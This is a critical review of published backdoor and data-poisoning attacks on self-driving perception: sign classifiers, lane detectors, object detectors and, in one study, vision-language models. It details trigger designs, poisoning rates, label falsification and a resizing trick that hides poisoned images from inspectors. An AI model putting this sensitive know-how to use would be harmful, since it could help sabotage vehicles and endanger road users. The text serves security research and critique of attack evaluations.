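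Even when Dunnett and colleagues poisoned every eligible picture, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still reported some true classes alongside the false one, and the vanishing attacks improved only where clean accuracy suffered badly. They got a stronger result by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever the network confidently gave a sign with the trigger its true class. On Faster R-CNN, the share of real signs that kept their true class fell from 99.0% to 26.8%, and the share that vanished rose from 0.5% to 62.0%. But an attacker needs control of the training code to add this penalty, and half of the training pictures in these experiments were poisoned.

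Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to backdoor a detector. That seems right for attacks that make signs vanish, but it is too sweeping for attacks that make signs misread, given their own figures for DINO and YOLOv5. The disagreement with Doan and colleagues may come partly from the set-up of the retest, which sorted signs into broad groups and dropped one large mixed class. The result for one detector is a poor guide to the result for another, and a supplier of poisoned pictures may not know which detector the customer will train.

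#### Why variety helps

Several other experiments support the explanation that pasted triggers fail when they look too much alike. Dunnett and colleagues tested one vanishing attack on everyday photographs. Varying the trigger's size during training, instead of keeping it fixed, raised the attack's success rate from 32–38% to 55–80%, depending on the detector.

*Detector Collapse* (2024) reports the same thing with a camera. In tests of 100 frames each, triggers with a fixed pattern lost much of their effect as the angle and distance changed. The attackers then used an image generator to put many slightly different basketballs into the training images, and a real basketball worked as the trigger across the angles and distances they tried. *DETOUR* (2026) similarly trains the network on a mug seen from several fields of view, so that the backdoor responds from different viewpoints.

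*Just Rotate it* (2022) uses the tilt of the sign as the trigger instead of a sticker. Rotating a digital image also rotates the background, so the network could have learned to respond to the tilted background and failed to react to a real tilted sign, whose surroundings stay upright. In photographs of a real stop sign, 30 for each angle, the attack's success was mostly similar to the digital tests, which suggests that the classifier had learned the tilt of the sign itself. The exception was a tilt of 15 degrees, where success dropped by about 15% to 40%. Signs on real roads also lean naturally, so a small tilt can occur without an attacker.

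### Triggers that an attacker can switch on

A sticker trigger stays visible after someone puts it up, so a road worker may remove it before the intended car arrives. Until it is removed, it affects every passing car that has a poisoned model. A light trigger avoids both problems because the attacker can turn it on for one car and off again afterwards.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LaserGuider*, used the spot from an ordinary laser pointer as the trigger. Their attacker can publish a poisoned dataset but cannot control how developers train on it, which is data poisoning in the strict sense. They drew artificial laser spots on 806 pictures of Chinese traffic signs, 5% of the training set, and relabelled them as "stop and yield" signs. The trained network would thus make a car stop where it should not, rather than run a stop sign.

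For the physical test, one person pointed a laser at real signs from more than 30 metres away while another photographed them from 5 to 30 metres. This gave 676 pictures with a red, green or blue spot. A network trained without poisoned data classified none of them as "stop and yield", so any success of the attack results from the poisoning.

The first attempt succeeded less than 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues then adjusted the size, transparency, position and brightness of the artificial spots, raising the success rate to 90.5% for red, 93.2% for green and 95.3% for blue. Accuracy on signs without a spot stayed above 95%, close to the unpoisoned network's 96.8%. Position had the largest effect. When the spot was always in the centre of the sign, the network learned to associate the trigger with that position, which a hand-held laser seldom hits exactly. Training with randomly placed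 spots made the network respond to a spot anywhere on the sign.

These percentages are probably too high. Xu and colleagues tested each adjustment on the same 676 photographs they used for the final figures, so the settings fit those photographs in particular. They also took two to five pictures from each position, so the set contains far fewer than 676 separate situations. Finally, they cropped each photograph so that the sign was complete and centred before giving it to a classifier, whereas a car's detector would first have to find the sign.

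A network poisoned with red spots responded to only 5% of green ones, and a network poisoned with green spots responded to only 2% of red ones. This selectivity is useful to an attacker who doesn't want stray lights to set off the backdoor. When Xu and colleagues split the same 806 pictures between red and green, both colours worked, at rates of 85.6% and 89.2% respectively. They concede that attackers may have no direct financial motive to target self-driving cars, and treat sign recognition as a case study for a more general technique.

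Anyone nearby can see a laser spot and could trace it back to the person holding the pointer. To avoid this, *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fluorescent ink that is transparent in ordinary light and turns red under ultraviolet light. The attacker paints a small heart on the sign, modelled on common street graffiti, and later shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. The attacker still has to touch the sign, but can do so days before the attack.

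Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker with far more control than the one in the laser study, someone who runs the entire training process and uploads the finished network for others to download. The results therefore show what a malicious model supplier could do, but not whether poisoned pictures in somebody else's dataset would have the same effect. The researchers varied the trigger well, photographing the glowing ink in different conditions, computing intermediate versions between pairs of photographs, and placing the results on signs in the training pictures.

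The attack had three versions: one hid a sign, one made a blank sign look like a stop sign, and one turned other signs into stop signs. Yuan and colleagues tried them on two object detectors and on two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They asked the vision-language models what the sign was and what the car should do. In one published answer, the model describes the sign fairly accurately, mentioning both the heart and the number 100 on it, but still calls it a stop sign and tells the car to stop.

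On 104 photographs of real signs, taken from 5 metres, every version of the attack succeeded at least 94.2% of the time (98 photographs) against every model, and in several cases 100% of the time. Performance without the trigger hardly changed. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues give no figure in their main results for how an unpoisoned network responds to the glowing heart. This matters most for the version that hides signs, since bright graffiti might make an unpoisoned detector miss a sign too.

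The test conditions were also favourable for the ink. The light in the main test was 1,000 lux, about as bright as a heavily overcast day, and both the camera and the lamp were 5 metres from the sign. Moving the lamp further away makes it easier to hide but weakens the glow.

The attack succeeded far less often when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign, because the sign was then too small in the picture for the network to respond to the heart. Yuan and colleagues reply that a car makes its decision only once it is close enough to recognise the sign. This is partly fair, since the network can't misread a sign that is too small to read. But a detector may well recognise a large, familiar sign before it can make out a small heart on it, so a car could correctly identify a stop sign at 40 metres, before the trigger begins to work. At 50 km/h, the car covers the last 20 metres in 1.4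 seconds.

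## Lane lines moved, bent or erased

Gu and colleagues poisoned a picture of a stop sign by replacing one word in its label. A lane label contains no such word. In the notation of Han and colleagues, it consists of n lines with m points each:

y = [l₁, …, lₙ], with l = {p₁, …, pₘ} for each line

An attacker has to redraw the lane line, which means deciding which way it should go and how far. Clean-label poisoning is also harder. Barni and colleagues could hide their faint wave in pictures of 50 km/h signs because the signs were sorted into classes. Road pictures have no such classes, so the attacker needs another way to make the model learn the wrong thing from correct labels.

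Lane detection makes the attack easier in one respect. The main types of lane detector all learn from the same labelled points, so one poisoned dataset can work against all of them.

The published success rates depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a line has moved far enough.

### Four ways to falsify a lane label

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines four changes an attacker can make to a label. A prime marks an altered line or point.

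| Change | New label for each line | Intended driving error |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | l′ = ∅ | The car has no lane to follow |
| Straightening | l′ = {p₁, …, pₖ, p′ₖ₊₁, …, p′ₘ}, where the new points continue the straight line fitted to p₁, …, pₖ | The car drives straight on where the road bends |
| Rotation by an angle α | l′ = {p₁, p′₂, …, p′ₘ}, where the angle between pⱼ and p′ⱼ, seen from p₁, is α | The car heads into the next lane or into oncoming traffic |
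| Offset by β pixels | l′ = {p′₁, …, p′ₘ}, where p′ⱼ = pⱼ + (β, 0) | The car no longer keeps to the middle of its lane |

An attacker who erases the lane lines has little control over what the car does next, because one car might hand control back to the driver while another keeps following its last known path. Straightening the lines has no effect on a straight road. Rotating or offsetting them gives the attacker the most control, because the attacker can choose both the direction and the amount.

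The formulas move points in the picture, and a picture is not a map. If a camera faces forward on a flat road, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears F·X/Z pixels from the middle of the picture, where F is again the focal length in pixels. An offset of β pixels therefore moves the point sideways on the road by

βZ/F metres

Zhang and colleagues used an offset of 60 pixels in their main tests. For a hypothetical camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this moves the lane by 0.6 metres at a point 10 metres ahead and by 3 metres at 50 metres ahead. Seen from above, the lane rotates by about 3.4 degrees instead of shifting sideways by a constant distance, so the car's final distance from the lane centre depends on its steering software's look-ahead distance.

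### Two cones and twenty pictures

Han and colleagues carried out the first attack of this kind, using a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one fallen, as the trigger. In the dirty-label version, they pasted the cones into road pictures, scaled them to suit the camera, and redrew the labeled lane boundary beside them so that it led into the lane on the left.

They poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 labelled training pictures in TuSimple, a standard dataset. They trained four lane detectors, one from each family, and tested each on the same 50 pictures with and without the cones. The table gives the average angle between the true and predicted directions of travel for the pictures with cones.

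| Lane detector | No poisoned pictures | 20 poisoned (0.55%) | 100 poisoned (2.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (segmentation) | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast (row-wise) | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet (curve-fitting) | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Poisoning twenty pictures was almost as effective as poisoning a hundred for three of the four detectors. On pictures without cones, the poisoned detectors were about as accurate as the unpoisoned ones, with average errors of 0.5 to 2.8 degrees.

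The paper's introduction also mentions a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned, but none of its tables contains that figure. In an appendix, Han and colleagues compute a conventional success rate from lane points, find it very low for every network, and argue that it misrepresents the attack. The angles are therefore a better measure of the attack than either success rate.

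#### An angle in the picture

Han and colleagues compute the angle as

α = arccos( g·t / (|g| |t|) )

where g is an arrow from the car's position to the midpoint between the far ends of the two true lane boundaries, and t is the same arrow for the predicted boundaries. Both arrows lie in the camera frame, so α is an angle in the picture and not on the road.

To convert it, suppose that the true lane runs straight ahead, that its far end is H pixels above the car's position in the picture, and that φ is the angle on the road. Then

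tan φ = (H/F) · tan α

With H = 400 and F = 1,000, the 16 to 25 degrees in the picture become roughly 6.5 to 10.5 degrees on the road. Another camera would give other values. TuSimple (2017), the company that released the pictures, states that it has no calibration file for the lane dataset, so nobody can convert the published angles exactly.

The smaller angle is still dangerous. A turn of 20 degrees in the picture would be about 8 degrees on this invented road, which puts the predicted path 4.4 metres off course at a distance of 30 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. But it would be wrong to conclude that a car would swerve by 20 degrees. (By the same formula, the rotation of 4.5 degrees that Zhang and colleagues chose comes to only 1.8 degrees on the road, about half as much as their offset.)

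Each of these measurements also applies to a single picture. In the dirty road patch attack, one misread frame moved the car by a fraction of a millimetre, so the cones would have to mislead the network in many consecutive frames, even as their apparent size and position changed.

#### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Someone checking the labels could spot a lane boundary that crosses a visible lane marking. For their clean-label version, Han and colleagues exploited the step in which software resizes every picture to the network's input size.

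Software that shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height turns each block of 16 pixels into one. Some scaling methods compute the new pixel from only four of those 16. An attacker can alter only those four so that the picture looks like one scene at full size and another after shrinking.

Han and colleagues started from a road that bends right, s₀, and a road that bends left with the two cones beside it, s₁. They searched for a picture s* that looks like the first and shrinks to the second:

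minimise over s*: ‖s* − s₀‖ + ‖scale(s*) − s₁‖

An inspector who opens the image s* sees a correctly labelled right-hand bend with no cones. During training, however, the network receives a left-hand bend with cones, still labelled as a right-hand bend. It learns to reverse the bend when cones are present, even though the attacker never supplied a label that looked wrong.

Using 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends, Han and colleagues' attack turned the predicted direction by an average of 21 to 35 degrees when the cones were in view. Unpoisoned networks erred by at most 4.3 degrees on the same images. The attack turned the direction further than the dirty-label version did on SCNN and UltraFast, but somewhat less on LaneATT and PolyLaneNet.

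The trick requires the attacker to know how the developer will shrink the pictures. Han and colleagues consider this a minor obstacle. Of the 21 public lane detectors they examined, 20 used one of two scaling methods from one of two software libraries, so an attacker could prepare some pictures for each combination.

But the size of the shrunken picture also matters, and the four detectors in the experiment use four different input sizes. A picture built to become a left-hand bend at 320 by 180 pixels will not generally become one at 800 by 288. An attacker who knows neither the method nor the size would have to prepare a set of pictures for every likely combination of the two, most of which would be wasted. The claim that the attack works without knowledge of the detector is therefore true of the dirty-label version but too strong for the clean-label one.

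The disguise also fails if someone looks at the images after they are shrunk. Han and colleagues reply that scaling and training usually run as a single process, so an annotation company would inspect only the originals. That reasonably describes current practice, but a developer could easily start checking the shrunken images too.

#### Runs on two vehicles

Han and colleagues tested the attack outdoors with a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle from Weston Robot. They placed real cones in a parking area and on an ordinary road. In the clean-label test they describe most fully, the small vehicle detected a right turn as a left turn, steered left and hit roadside trees. Other published examples show wrong lane lines from all four detectors and with the cones at different distances from the camera.

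This test was stronger evidence than a photograph of a Post-it note on a stop sign, because a vehicle drove on the poisoned network's output. But Han and colleagues report the runs only as examples. They do not give the speed or the number of attempts and failures, and they describe no runs in which an unpoisoned network passed the same cones. The collision shows that a backdoor can steer a small vehicle off the road, but the success rate is unknown.

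### Why mud works from any angle

Zhang and colleagues retested the cones under changing conditions and measured the share of lane points that landed where the attacker wanted them. On LaneATT, this share was 94% with the cones in their original place, 55% with the cones elsewhere in the picture, and 51% in simulated strong sunlight.

The first comparison makes the cones look slightly worse than they are, because Han and colleagues deliberately tied the backdoor to one arrangement in one position so that stray cones would not set it off. The loss of effectiveness in sunlight is a more serious weakness, since an attacker cannot choose the weather on the day the target car drives past.

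Zhang and colleagues used mud as the trigger in their own attack, BadLANE. A cone has a particular outline, which changes with distance and viewing angle, whereas a splash of mud can have any outline. They generated a new splash for every poisoned picture, with a random shape and position, and took its shades of brown from photographs of real mud. The pictures had only a certain amount of scattered brown in common, so the network could learn to respond to that, whether it was on the road or on the lens.

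Sun, shade and rain change the colour of the mud, so a random shape alone is not enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator to produce patterns that affect the network's internal features as mud does in different weather, and used these patterns in most of the poisoned pictures. To measure those features, they needed a clean network of the type they were attacking. They assume the attacker can access only the training data, but this part of the method works best for someone who also knows which kind of detector the developer will use.

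They then removed the two components one after the other. Without the generator, the average score under changed weather fell by 5 to 10 points, while the score under changed views stayed about the same. When they also replaced the shapeless mud with a brown square in a fixed place, the score under changed views fell from 84–94% to 71–74%. Each component therefore works roughly as designed. In digital tests, ten mud images not used in training also activated the backdoor.

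BadLANE scored between 83% and 95%, depending on the detector, when 10% of the TuSimple training pictures (about 363) were poisoned. It scored between 67% and 88% when 1% (about 36) were poisoned. These scores are averages over unchanged pictures and eight kinds of digital change in view or weather.

#### The indoor runs

Zhang and colleagues put a poisoned LaneATT network on a JetBot, a small hobby robot, and let the robot drive along a straight model road at 1 km/h. They laid printed mud stickers on the road or dirtied as much as a tenth of the lens, and counted the attack as successful if the robot left its lane. They made 180 runs, 20 for each combination of test conditions.

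| Conditions | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers on the road | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary indoor light, camera level | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Ordinary indoor light, camera tilted down | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Bright light, camera level | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Zhang and colleagues counted their runs, unlike Han and colleagues, and the difference between 4 lane departures in 60 runs and 55 in 60 is far too large to be due to chance. They also measured whether the vehicle stayed in its lane, which is what matters to a driver.

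It is unclear how much of the effect came from the poisoning, because all the runs used the poisoned network. Dirt on a lens can confuse an unpoisoned network too, so some of the 49 departures with a dirty lens might have happened anyway. The same doubt applies to the stickers, which were the size of a sheet of A4 paper and so large beside a robot of this kind. A further 60 runs with the stickers in place and an unpoisoned network would have settled the question.

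The robot's low speed also helps the attacker. At 1 km/h it covers 28 centimetres per second, so a sticker stays in view for a long time and the wrong steering can build up. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres per second and would pass an ordinary splash of mud almost at once.

### Why a failed trigger still scores 53%

Zhang and colleagues define the attack success rate as

ASR = Σ C* / Σ S*

where S* is the number of lane points in the falsified label of a test picture, and C* is the number that the network's output matches to within 20 pixels. With an offset of 60 pixels, a network that ignores the trigger and traces the true lines should miss every point and score close to zero.

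For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tried a plain white square as the trigger. Its success rate on PolyLaneNet stayed between 52.6% and 52.9% in all nine conditions, including when they moved it, resized it or covered it with simulated snow. Such a steady rate suggests that the trigger had no effect. The weakest triggers on the other detectors also had success rates between about 51% and 54%.

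The most likely explanation is how TuSimple scores empty rows. Its accuracy measure, which Sato and Chen describe in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, checks each line at a fixed set of rows in the picture and divides the number of matches by the number of rows. Many lines do not reach every row, because they end below the horizon or leave the picture at the side. The labels contain a placeholder in those rows, and TuSimple's scoring software counts a match when the output has a placeholder there too.

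Suppose the software checks a hypothetical lane line at 50 rows, 25 of which are empty. The attacker wants the network to place the line 60 pixels to the right, but the trigger has no effect and the network finds the line where it really is. The attack still scores 50%, because the 25 empty rows match the attacker's target even though none of the visible points do. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss empty rows, but a minimum score of this kind would explain why such different triggers and detectors all produce similar results.

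A rough correction treats 53% as zero and stretches the rest of the scale to fit:

corrected score = (ASR − 53) / (100 − 53)

| Lane detector | Mud, 1% poisoned | Mud, 10% poisoned | Cones, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 74% → 45% | 93% → 85% | 70% → 37% |
| UFLD v2 | 85% → 67% | 92% → 82% | 71% → 38% |
| PolyLaneNet | 67% → 29% | 83% → 65% | 67% → 30% |
| RESA | 88% → 75% | 95% → 90% | 72% → 41% |

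The correction barely weakens the claim that mud works at a poisoning rate of 10%. It matters much more at 1%, where an uncorrected score of 67% on PolyLaneNet means that fewer than a third of the visible points moved as intended. The correction also helps BadLANE in one way. It widens the mud's lead over the cones from about 20 points in the published averages to between 35 and 49 points, because the floor had raised the weaker attack's score more.

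#### Straight lines on gentle bends

The lowest scores were much higher for the straightening attack. Every method scored between 93% and 95% on LaneATT, UFLD v2 and RESA, and between 86% and 87% on PolyLaneNet. This includes the white square, which had no effect on PolyLaneNet in the offset test. BadLANE's average lead over the other methods was less than half a percentage point.

Geometry explains much of this. On a bend of radius R, the road has moved sideways from a straight line by about Z²/(2R) metres at a distance of Z metres. In the picture, the gap between the true line and the straightened one is therefore

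F·Z/(2R) pixels

For the invented camera and a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the gap between the bend and the attacker's straight line grows by half a pixel per metre of distance and reaches the 20-pixel tolerance at 40 metres. If the camera sits 1.5 metres above the road, the first 40 metres take up about 90% of the road's height in the picture. A network that traces the bend perfectly would therefore agree with the attacker's line at about 90% of the visible rows, and the empty rows would raise the score further.

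Zhang and colleagues partly concede this point, noting that the network's outputs with and without the trigger may overlap heavily. Because of this overlap, these scores are not evidence that anyone has straightened a lane. A fair test would use only sharp bends and count only the points where the two lines clearly diverge.

Disappearance is the easiest of the four to judge, because if a network ignores the trigger, it still finds the lines and the attack scores low. This makes the disappearance result the safest one from the digital tests to accept as published. The white square scored as little as 9% and the cones between 34% and 47%, while BadLANE scored between 91% and 97%.

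#### Points and driving

A point-based score can make a failed attack look effective, but it can also hide a dangerous one, as Han and colleagues found. Their attack redraws only the lane the car is in, while the score covers every lane line in the image. With the trigger cones in view, their poisoned SCNN network still matched 70% of the lane points, compared with 94% without them, even though the predicted direction had swung far to one side.

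Sato and Chen give reasons to expect both outcomes. The measure weights distant points the same as near ones, and a line two lanes away the same as the line beside the car, although steering depends mostly on the near points and the line beside the car. They also see no justification for the 20-pixel tolerance, since a car can stay centred between two detected lines that are both more than 20 pixels too far out, as long as they run parallel to the real ones.

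They propose to measure the car's greatest distance from the lane centre while it drives on the network's output:

max |Lₜ − Cₜ| over the time steps t

where Lₜ is the car's sideways position and Cₜ the position of the lane centre. When they attacked unpoisoned detectors with simulated road patches, the benchmark's accuracy had no statistically significant relation to this distance. In one example, SCNN scored 79% and PolyLaneNet 76%, yet PolyLaneNet's lines still roughly followed the road and SCNN's were badly broken up.

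None of the lane-poisoning studies reports this distance. Han and colleagues come closest in their digital tests, because their angle depends only on the car's own lane. Zhang and colleagues object that a large angle is not always the goal, since an attacker who wants to shift the line by 60 pixels has failed if it swings across the whole road. Han's group measures how wrong the network's output is, while Zhang's group measures how closely it matches what the attacker intended.

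### Triggers painted in by an image generator

Pasted mud can look out of place to someone inspecting the training data. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DBALD that calculates where to place the trigger and paints it into the scene.

To find the position, they use a clean network of the same type as the one they want to attack. For each pixel at row i and column j, they compute how strongly a small change there would affect the training loss:

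M(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼₖ|

The sum runs over the pixel's three colour values. The loss L depends on the attacker's aim, so the best spot for making lines disappear can differ from the best spot for moving them. The attacker then picks the patch of road with the highest total M. An image generator repaints that patch with a small cone or a little mud, with extra penalties for distorting the lane markings and the surroundings.

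Liao and colleagues tested the attack mainly on CULane, a dataset of busy city roads that is harder to attack than TuSimple's motorways. With 10% of the pictures poisoned and an offset of 60 pixels, DBALD scored 74% on LaneATT. When they reran the older attacks themselves, the cones scored 64% and BadLANE scored 54%. DBALD's lead was smaller on some other detectors. On ADNet, the most resistant of the four, its offset score was only 1 point higher than the cones' score.

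The floor is lower on CULane. In the supplement to the CVPR conference version of *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2026), a trigger only 10 pixels across scored 32%. A trigger that does nothing should not score higher, so the floor is probably 32% or lower. With a floor of 32%, the 74% score is roughly 62% of the way from the floor to 100%.

According to the supplement, the attack remains fairly strong with less poisoned data, with offset scores of 64% on LaneATT and 68% on RESA at a poisoning rate of 1%. The supplement gives that 1% as 177 pictures, but 1% of CULane's training set would be 880, since the paper puts the full set at 88,000. The experiments may have used only part of the dataset, in which case the rate is a better guide than the count.

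#### How much the attacker needs to know

In the threat model, the attacker knows which lane detector the victim will use, an assumption that Han and colleagues had deliberately avoided.

The results suggest that the assumption matters less than the design implies. When Liao and colleagues put the painted mud in a random place, the offset score on LaneATT fell from 74% to 69%, and the disappearance score fell by less than 1 point. When they attacked RESA using positions calculated for LaneATT, the score was 71%, which is 6 points lower than with positions calculated for RESA itself and 2 points higher than with random positions.

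Knowing what the customer's roads look like may matter more. According to the supplement, mud-like textures did not appear in the clean pictures, and cone-like shapes appeared in only 129. This rarity helps the attacker, but it also means that accuracy on those pictures cannot show how often ordinary mud would set off the backdoor on a real road. A company that collects its data on building sites or farm tracks would have many correctly labelled pictures of mud, so the same poisoning might fail there.

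#### One hundred photographs

Liao and colleagues also photographed two types of real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night, and fed the 100 photographs to a poisoned LaneATT network. The offset attack had a success rate of 57%, and a separate set of 50 photographs of real mud gave 62%. They had not retrained the network on pictures from these roads, so a lower success rate than in the digital tests was to be expected.

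It is unclear what the 57% measures. It may mean that the attack worked on 57 of 100 photographs. But the paper defines the success rate of offset attacks by lane points, and if the 57% is a share of points, the floor matters again. The floor cannot be as high as TuSimple's 53% here, because simulated rain, blur and obstructions lowered the score on the same photographs to between 45% and 49%. If it is near CULane's 32%, only about 37% of the visible points moved as intended.

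Liao and colleagues give no score for the same roads without cones, or for an unpoisoned network that sees the cones. Either score would have resolved the question. They write in the supplement that the cones "consistently" caused the intended failures, but this is hard to reconcile with 57%, however that figure is interpreted. The photographs do suggest that a trigger painted by an image generator can carry over to a real object. However, the test used still photographs, and the network's output did not steer a vehicle.

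## Pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles missed or invented

A map that records lanes and stop signs gives a car some protection against misreading them. Maps do not show pedestrians, other vehicles or debris, so the car depends on its sensors to detect these. For camera images, it uses an object detector.

A detector proposes boxes, scores how likely each is to contain an object, and classifies its contents. Software then discards the low-scoring boxes and merges overlapping boxes of the same class.

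Training penalises each kind of mistake separately. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, write the loss as

L = λ₁ · L(name) + λ₂ · L(position) + λ₃ · L(presence)

where the three terms measure errors in the class, in the box's coordinates and in the judgement that something is there, and the λs are weights. An attacker who relabels a person as a stop sign acts on the first term. Deleting the person's box acts on the third, because training treats any part of a picture without a labelled box as background. The network then receives a picture of a pedestrian as an example of empty road.

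### Four ways to poison the boxes

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) defined four attacks on object detectors. They pasted a small, half-transparent chessboard pattern into everyday photographs from the public PASCAL VOC and COCO collections and changed the labels to suit each attack. They poisoned 10% of the pictures to make detectors report nonexistent objects, 30% to make them misclassify objects and 20% to make them miss objects. The ranges in the table cover Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

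| Attack | Change to the labels | Attack success rate | After retraining on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object appears | Add a "person" box around the trigger | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| One object is renamed | Call the object with the trigger a "person" | 59–88% | 18% |
| Every object is renamed | Call everything in the picture a "person" | 47–76% | 14–15% |
| An object vanishes | Delete the box of a person with the trigger | 55–80% | 51–63% |

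The poisoned detectors gave the invented people an average confidence above 0.95. For real people they missed, the average confidence fell from above 0.75 to below 0.22. The pattern hid fewer than 5% of people from unpoisoned detectors, so it did not work simply by covering people up.

For the last column, Chan and colleagues retrained COCO-poisoned detectors on clean VOC pictures. Inventing a person depends only on recognizing the trigger, and nothing in the clean pictures counteracts that. Renaming an object also depends on how the network represents the object, which retraining can change. After retraining, the trigger still made the detectors label 38% of cars as people, but only 5% of televisions, a class that the two datasets define differently.

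The attack that makes the model detect a nonexistent person worked best and needed the fewest poisoned images, and retraining barely weakened it. Chan and colleagues point out that a false pedestrian on a motorway could make a car brake and cause an accident. If the results also hold for driving data, poisoning is better suited to causing needless braking than to hiding a person.

### Why a pedestrian is hard to hide

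As with signs, a trigger that hides a pedestrian has to suppress every correct box, even though the person is still in plain view. Suppose a detector proposes five boxes around a pedestrian, and the trigger pushes each one below the threshold with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. All five disappear only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A wrong name needs just one box, so even if the trigger renames each box with a probability of 50%, the wrong name appears 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The true gap is smaller because real boxes all contain the same trigger and so are not independent.

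Part of this gap comes from how researchers define success. The double labels that Dunnett and colleagues found on traffic signs appeared on everyday photographs too, and they count as successful renaming. An object counts as hidden only when the detector no longer reports its true class. The same test can be applied to renaming, by subtracting the share of objects that kept their true name from 100%:

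| Detector (COCO photographs) | Renaming: wrong name reported | Renaming: true name gone | Vanishing: true name gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99% | 24% | 35% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99% | 55% | 40% |
| DINO | 99% | 42% | 97% |

By the stricter test, hiding an object was easier than properly renaming it on two of the three detectors. The comparison is rough because the two attacks poisoned different shares of the data. On traffic-sign pictures, renaming removed the true name more often than hiding did on three of the four detectors, and equally often on the fourth. Adding a false name is therefore clearly easier than hiding an object, but replacing the true name is about as hard as removing it.

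Dunnett and colleagues treat the two attacks as one problem, since a vanished object is an object renamed "background". The penalty in their own attack, BadDet+, which they also used on traffic signs, applies to every box that overlaps a triggered object and still has its true class:

penalty = −log(1 − σ(z − τ)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here z is the network's raw score for the true class and τ is a chosen limit. The penalty is less than 0.01 for a score 5 below the limit, 0.69 for a score at the limit, and 5 for a score 5 above it. Every surviving box adds to the total, so training suppresses all of them at once. On COCO, the penalty raised the share of hidden objects to between 97% and 98% on all three detectors. It also lowered DINO's accuracy on clean pictures from 50 points to 44.

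Dunnett and colleagues also object to measuring vanishing attacks by mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors. Missed objects lower the score, but so do false, duplicate or badly placed boxes. One earlier attack shrank the labelled boxes of triggered objects to zero size, and its designers judged it by the drop in mAP. Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoned detectors often drew duplicate boxes, or phantom boxes beside the object, which lowered the score even when the detectors still found the object. When they counted objects one by one, the attack hid 29% of them on FCOS and 44% on Faster R-CNN, but 98% on DINO.

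An attack can also hide more people if the trigger's size varies with theirs in the training images. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* reports that a BadDet-style attack with a fixed-size trigger hid 20% of people from YOLOv5 at a poisoning rate of 10%. With a trigger scaled to each person, the attack hid 86% at the same poisoning rate and 58% at a rate of 1%.

### Flooding and blinding the detector

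The attacks so far mostly affect an object near the trigger. *Detector Collapse* describes two attacks that disable the whole detector whenever the trigger is anywhere in the picture. One floods the output with false boxes, and the other makes the network treat everything as background. The attacker controls the training and adds terms to the loss, leaving all the labels unchanged.

These terms flood the detector with boxes by rewarding small boxes, confident class labels and high scores for empty regions. Small boxes overlap less, so the merging step keeps more of them. That step may also have to compare every box with every other, which takes up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes, or 4,950 for a hundred boxes and about 50 million for ten thousand.

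| COCO photographs | mAP, no trigger | mAP, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, unpoisoned | 35.3 | 32.6 |
| YOLOv5, flooding | 34.5 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv5, blinding | 34.1 | 8.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, unpoisoned | 37.4 | 33.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, flooding | 35.8 | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, blinding | 36.0 | 6.6 |

The objection to mAP applies here too. Many confident false boxes can bring the score close to zero even if the detector still draws a correct box around every real pedestrian. A planner might then stop the car for the false obstacles rather than drive into someone. The blinding attack endangers pedestrians more directly, and its low score does reflect missed objects.

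On a desktop graphics card, flooding raised YOLOv5's processing time from 6 to 138 milliseconds per picture. A car at 50 km/h travels 9 centimetres in 6 milliseconds and 1.9 metres in 138 milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would deliver about four more before the detector finished the first, so the software would have to skip pictures or fall behind.

In the physical test, a real basketball triggered the backdoor in about three quarters of frames, whether averaged over viewing angles or over distances. A printed basketball with a fixed appearance triggered it in 48% of frames averaged over angles and 38% averaged over distances. But the camera was only 1 to 5 metres away, and at the farthest position the real ball worked in 41% of frames. A car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in 0.36 seconds, so a trigger that works only at that range would take effect too late to hide an obstacle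 the car had already detected.

### A person under an umbrella

Zhao and colleagues use an arrangement of two ordinary objects as the trigger. The attacker looks for training pictures in which a person stands under an umbrella, and defines this by the boxes alone:

- the person's left and right edges lie between those of the umbrella;
- the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box.

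The attacker then deletes the person's label or changes it to "stop sign", and never edits an image. A dishonest annotator could do this without changing the training software. In COCO, 1,779 of the 118,287 training pictures met the conditions, a poisoning rate of 1.5%. The attack became reliable at rates above about 0.9%.

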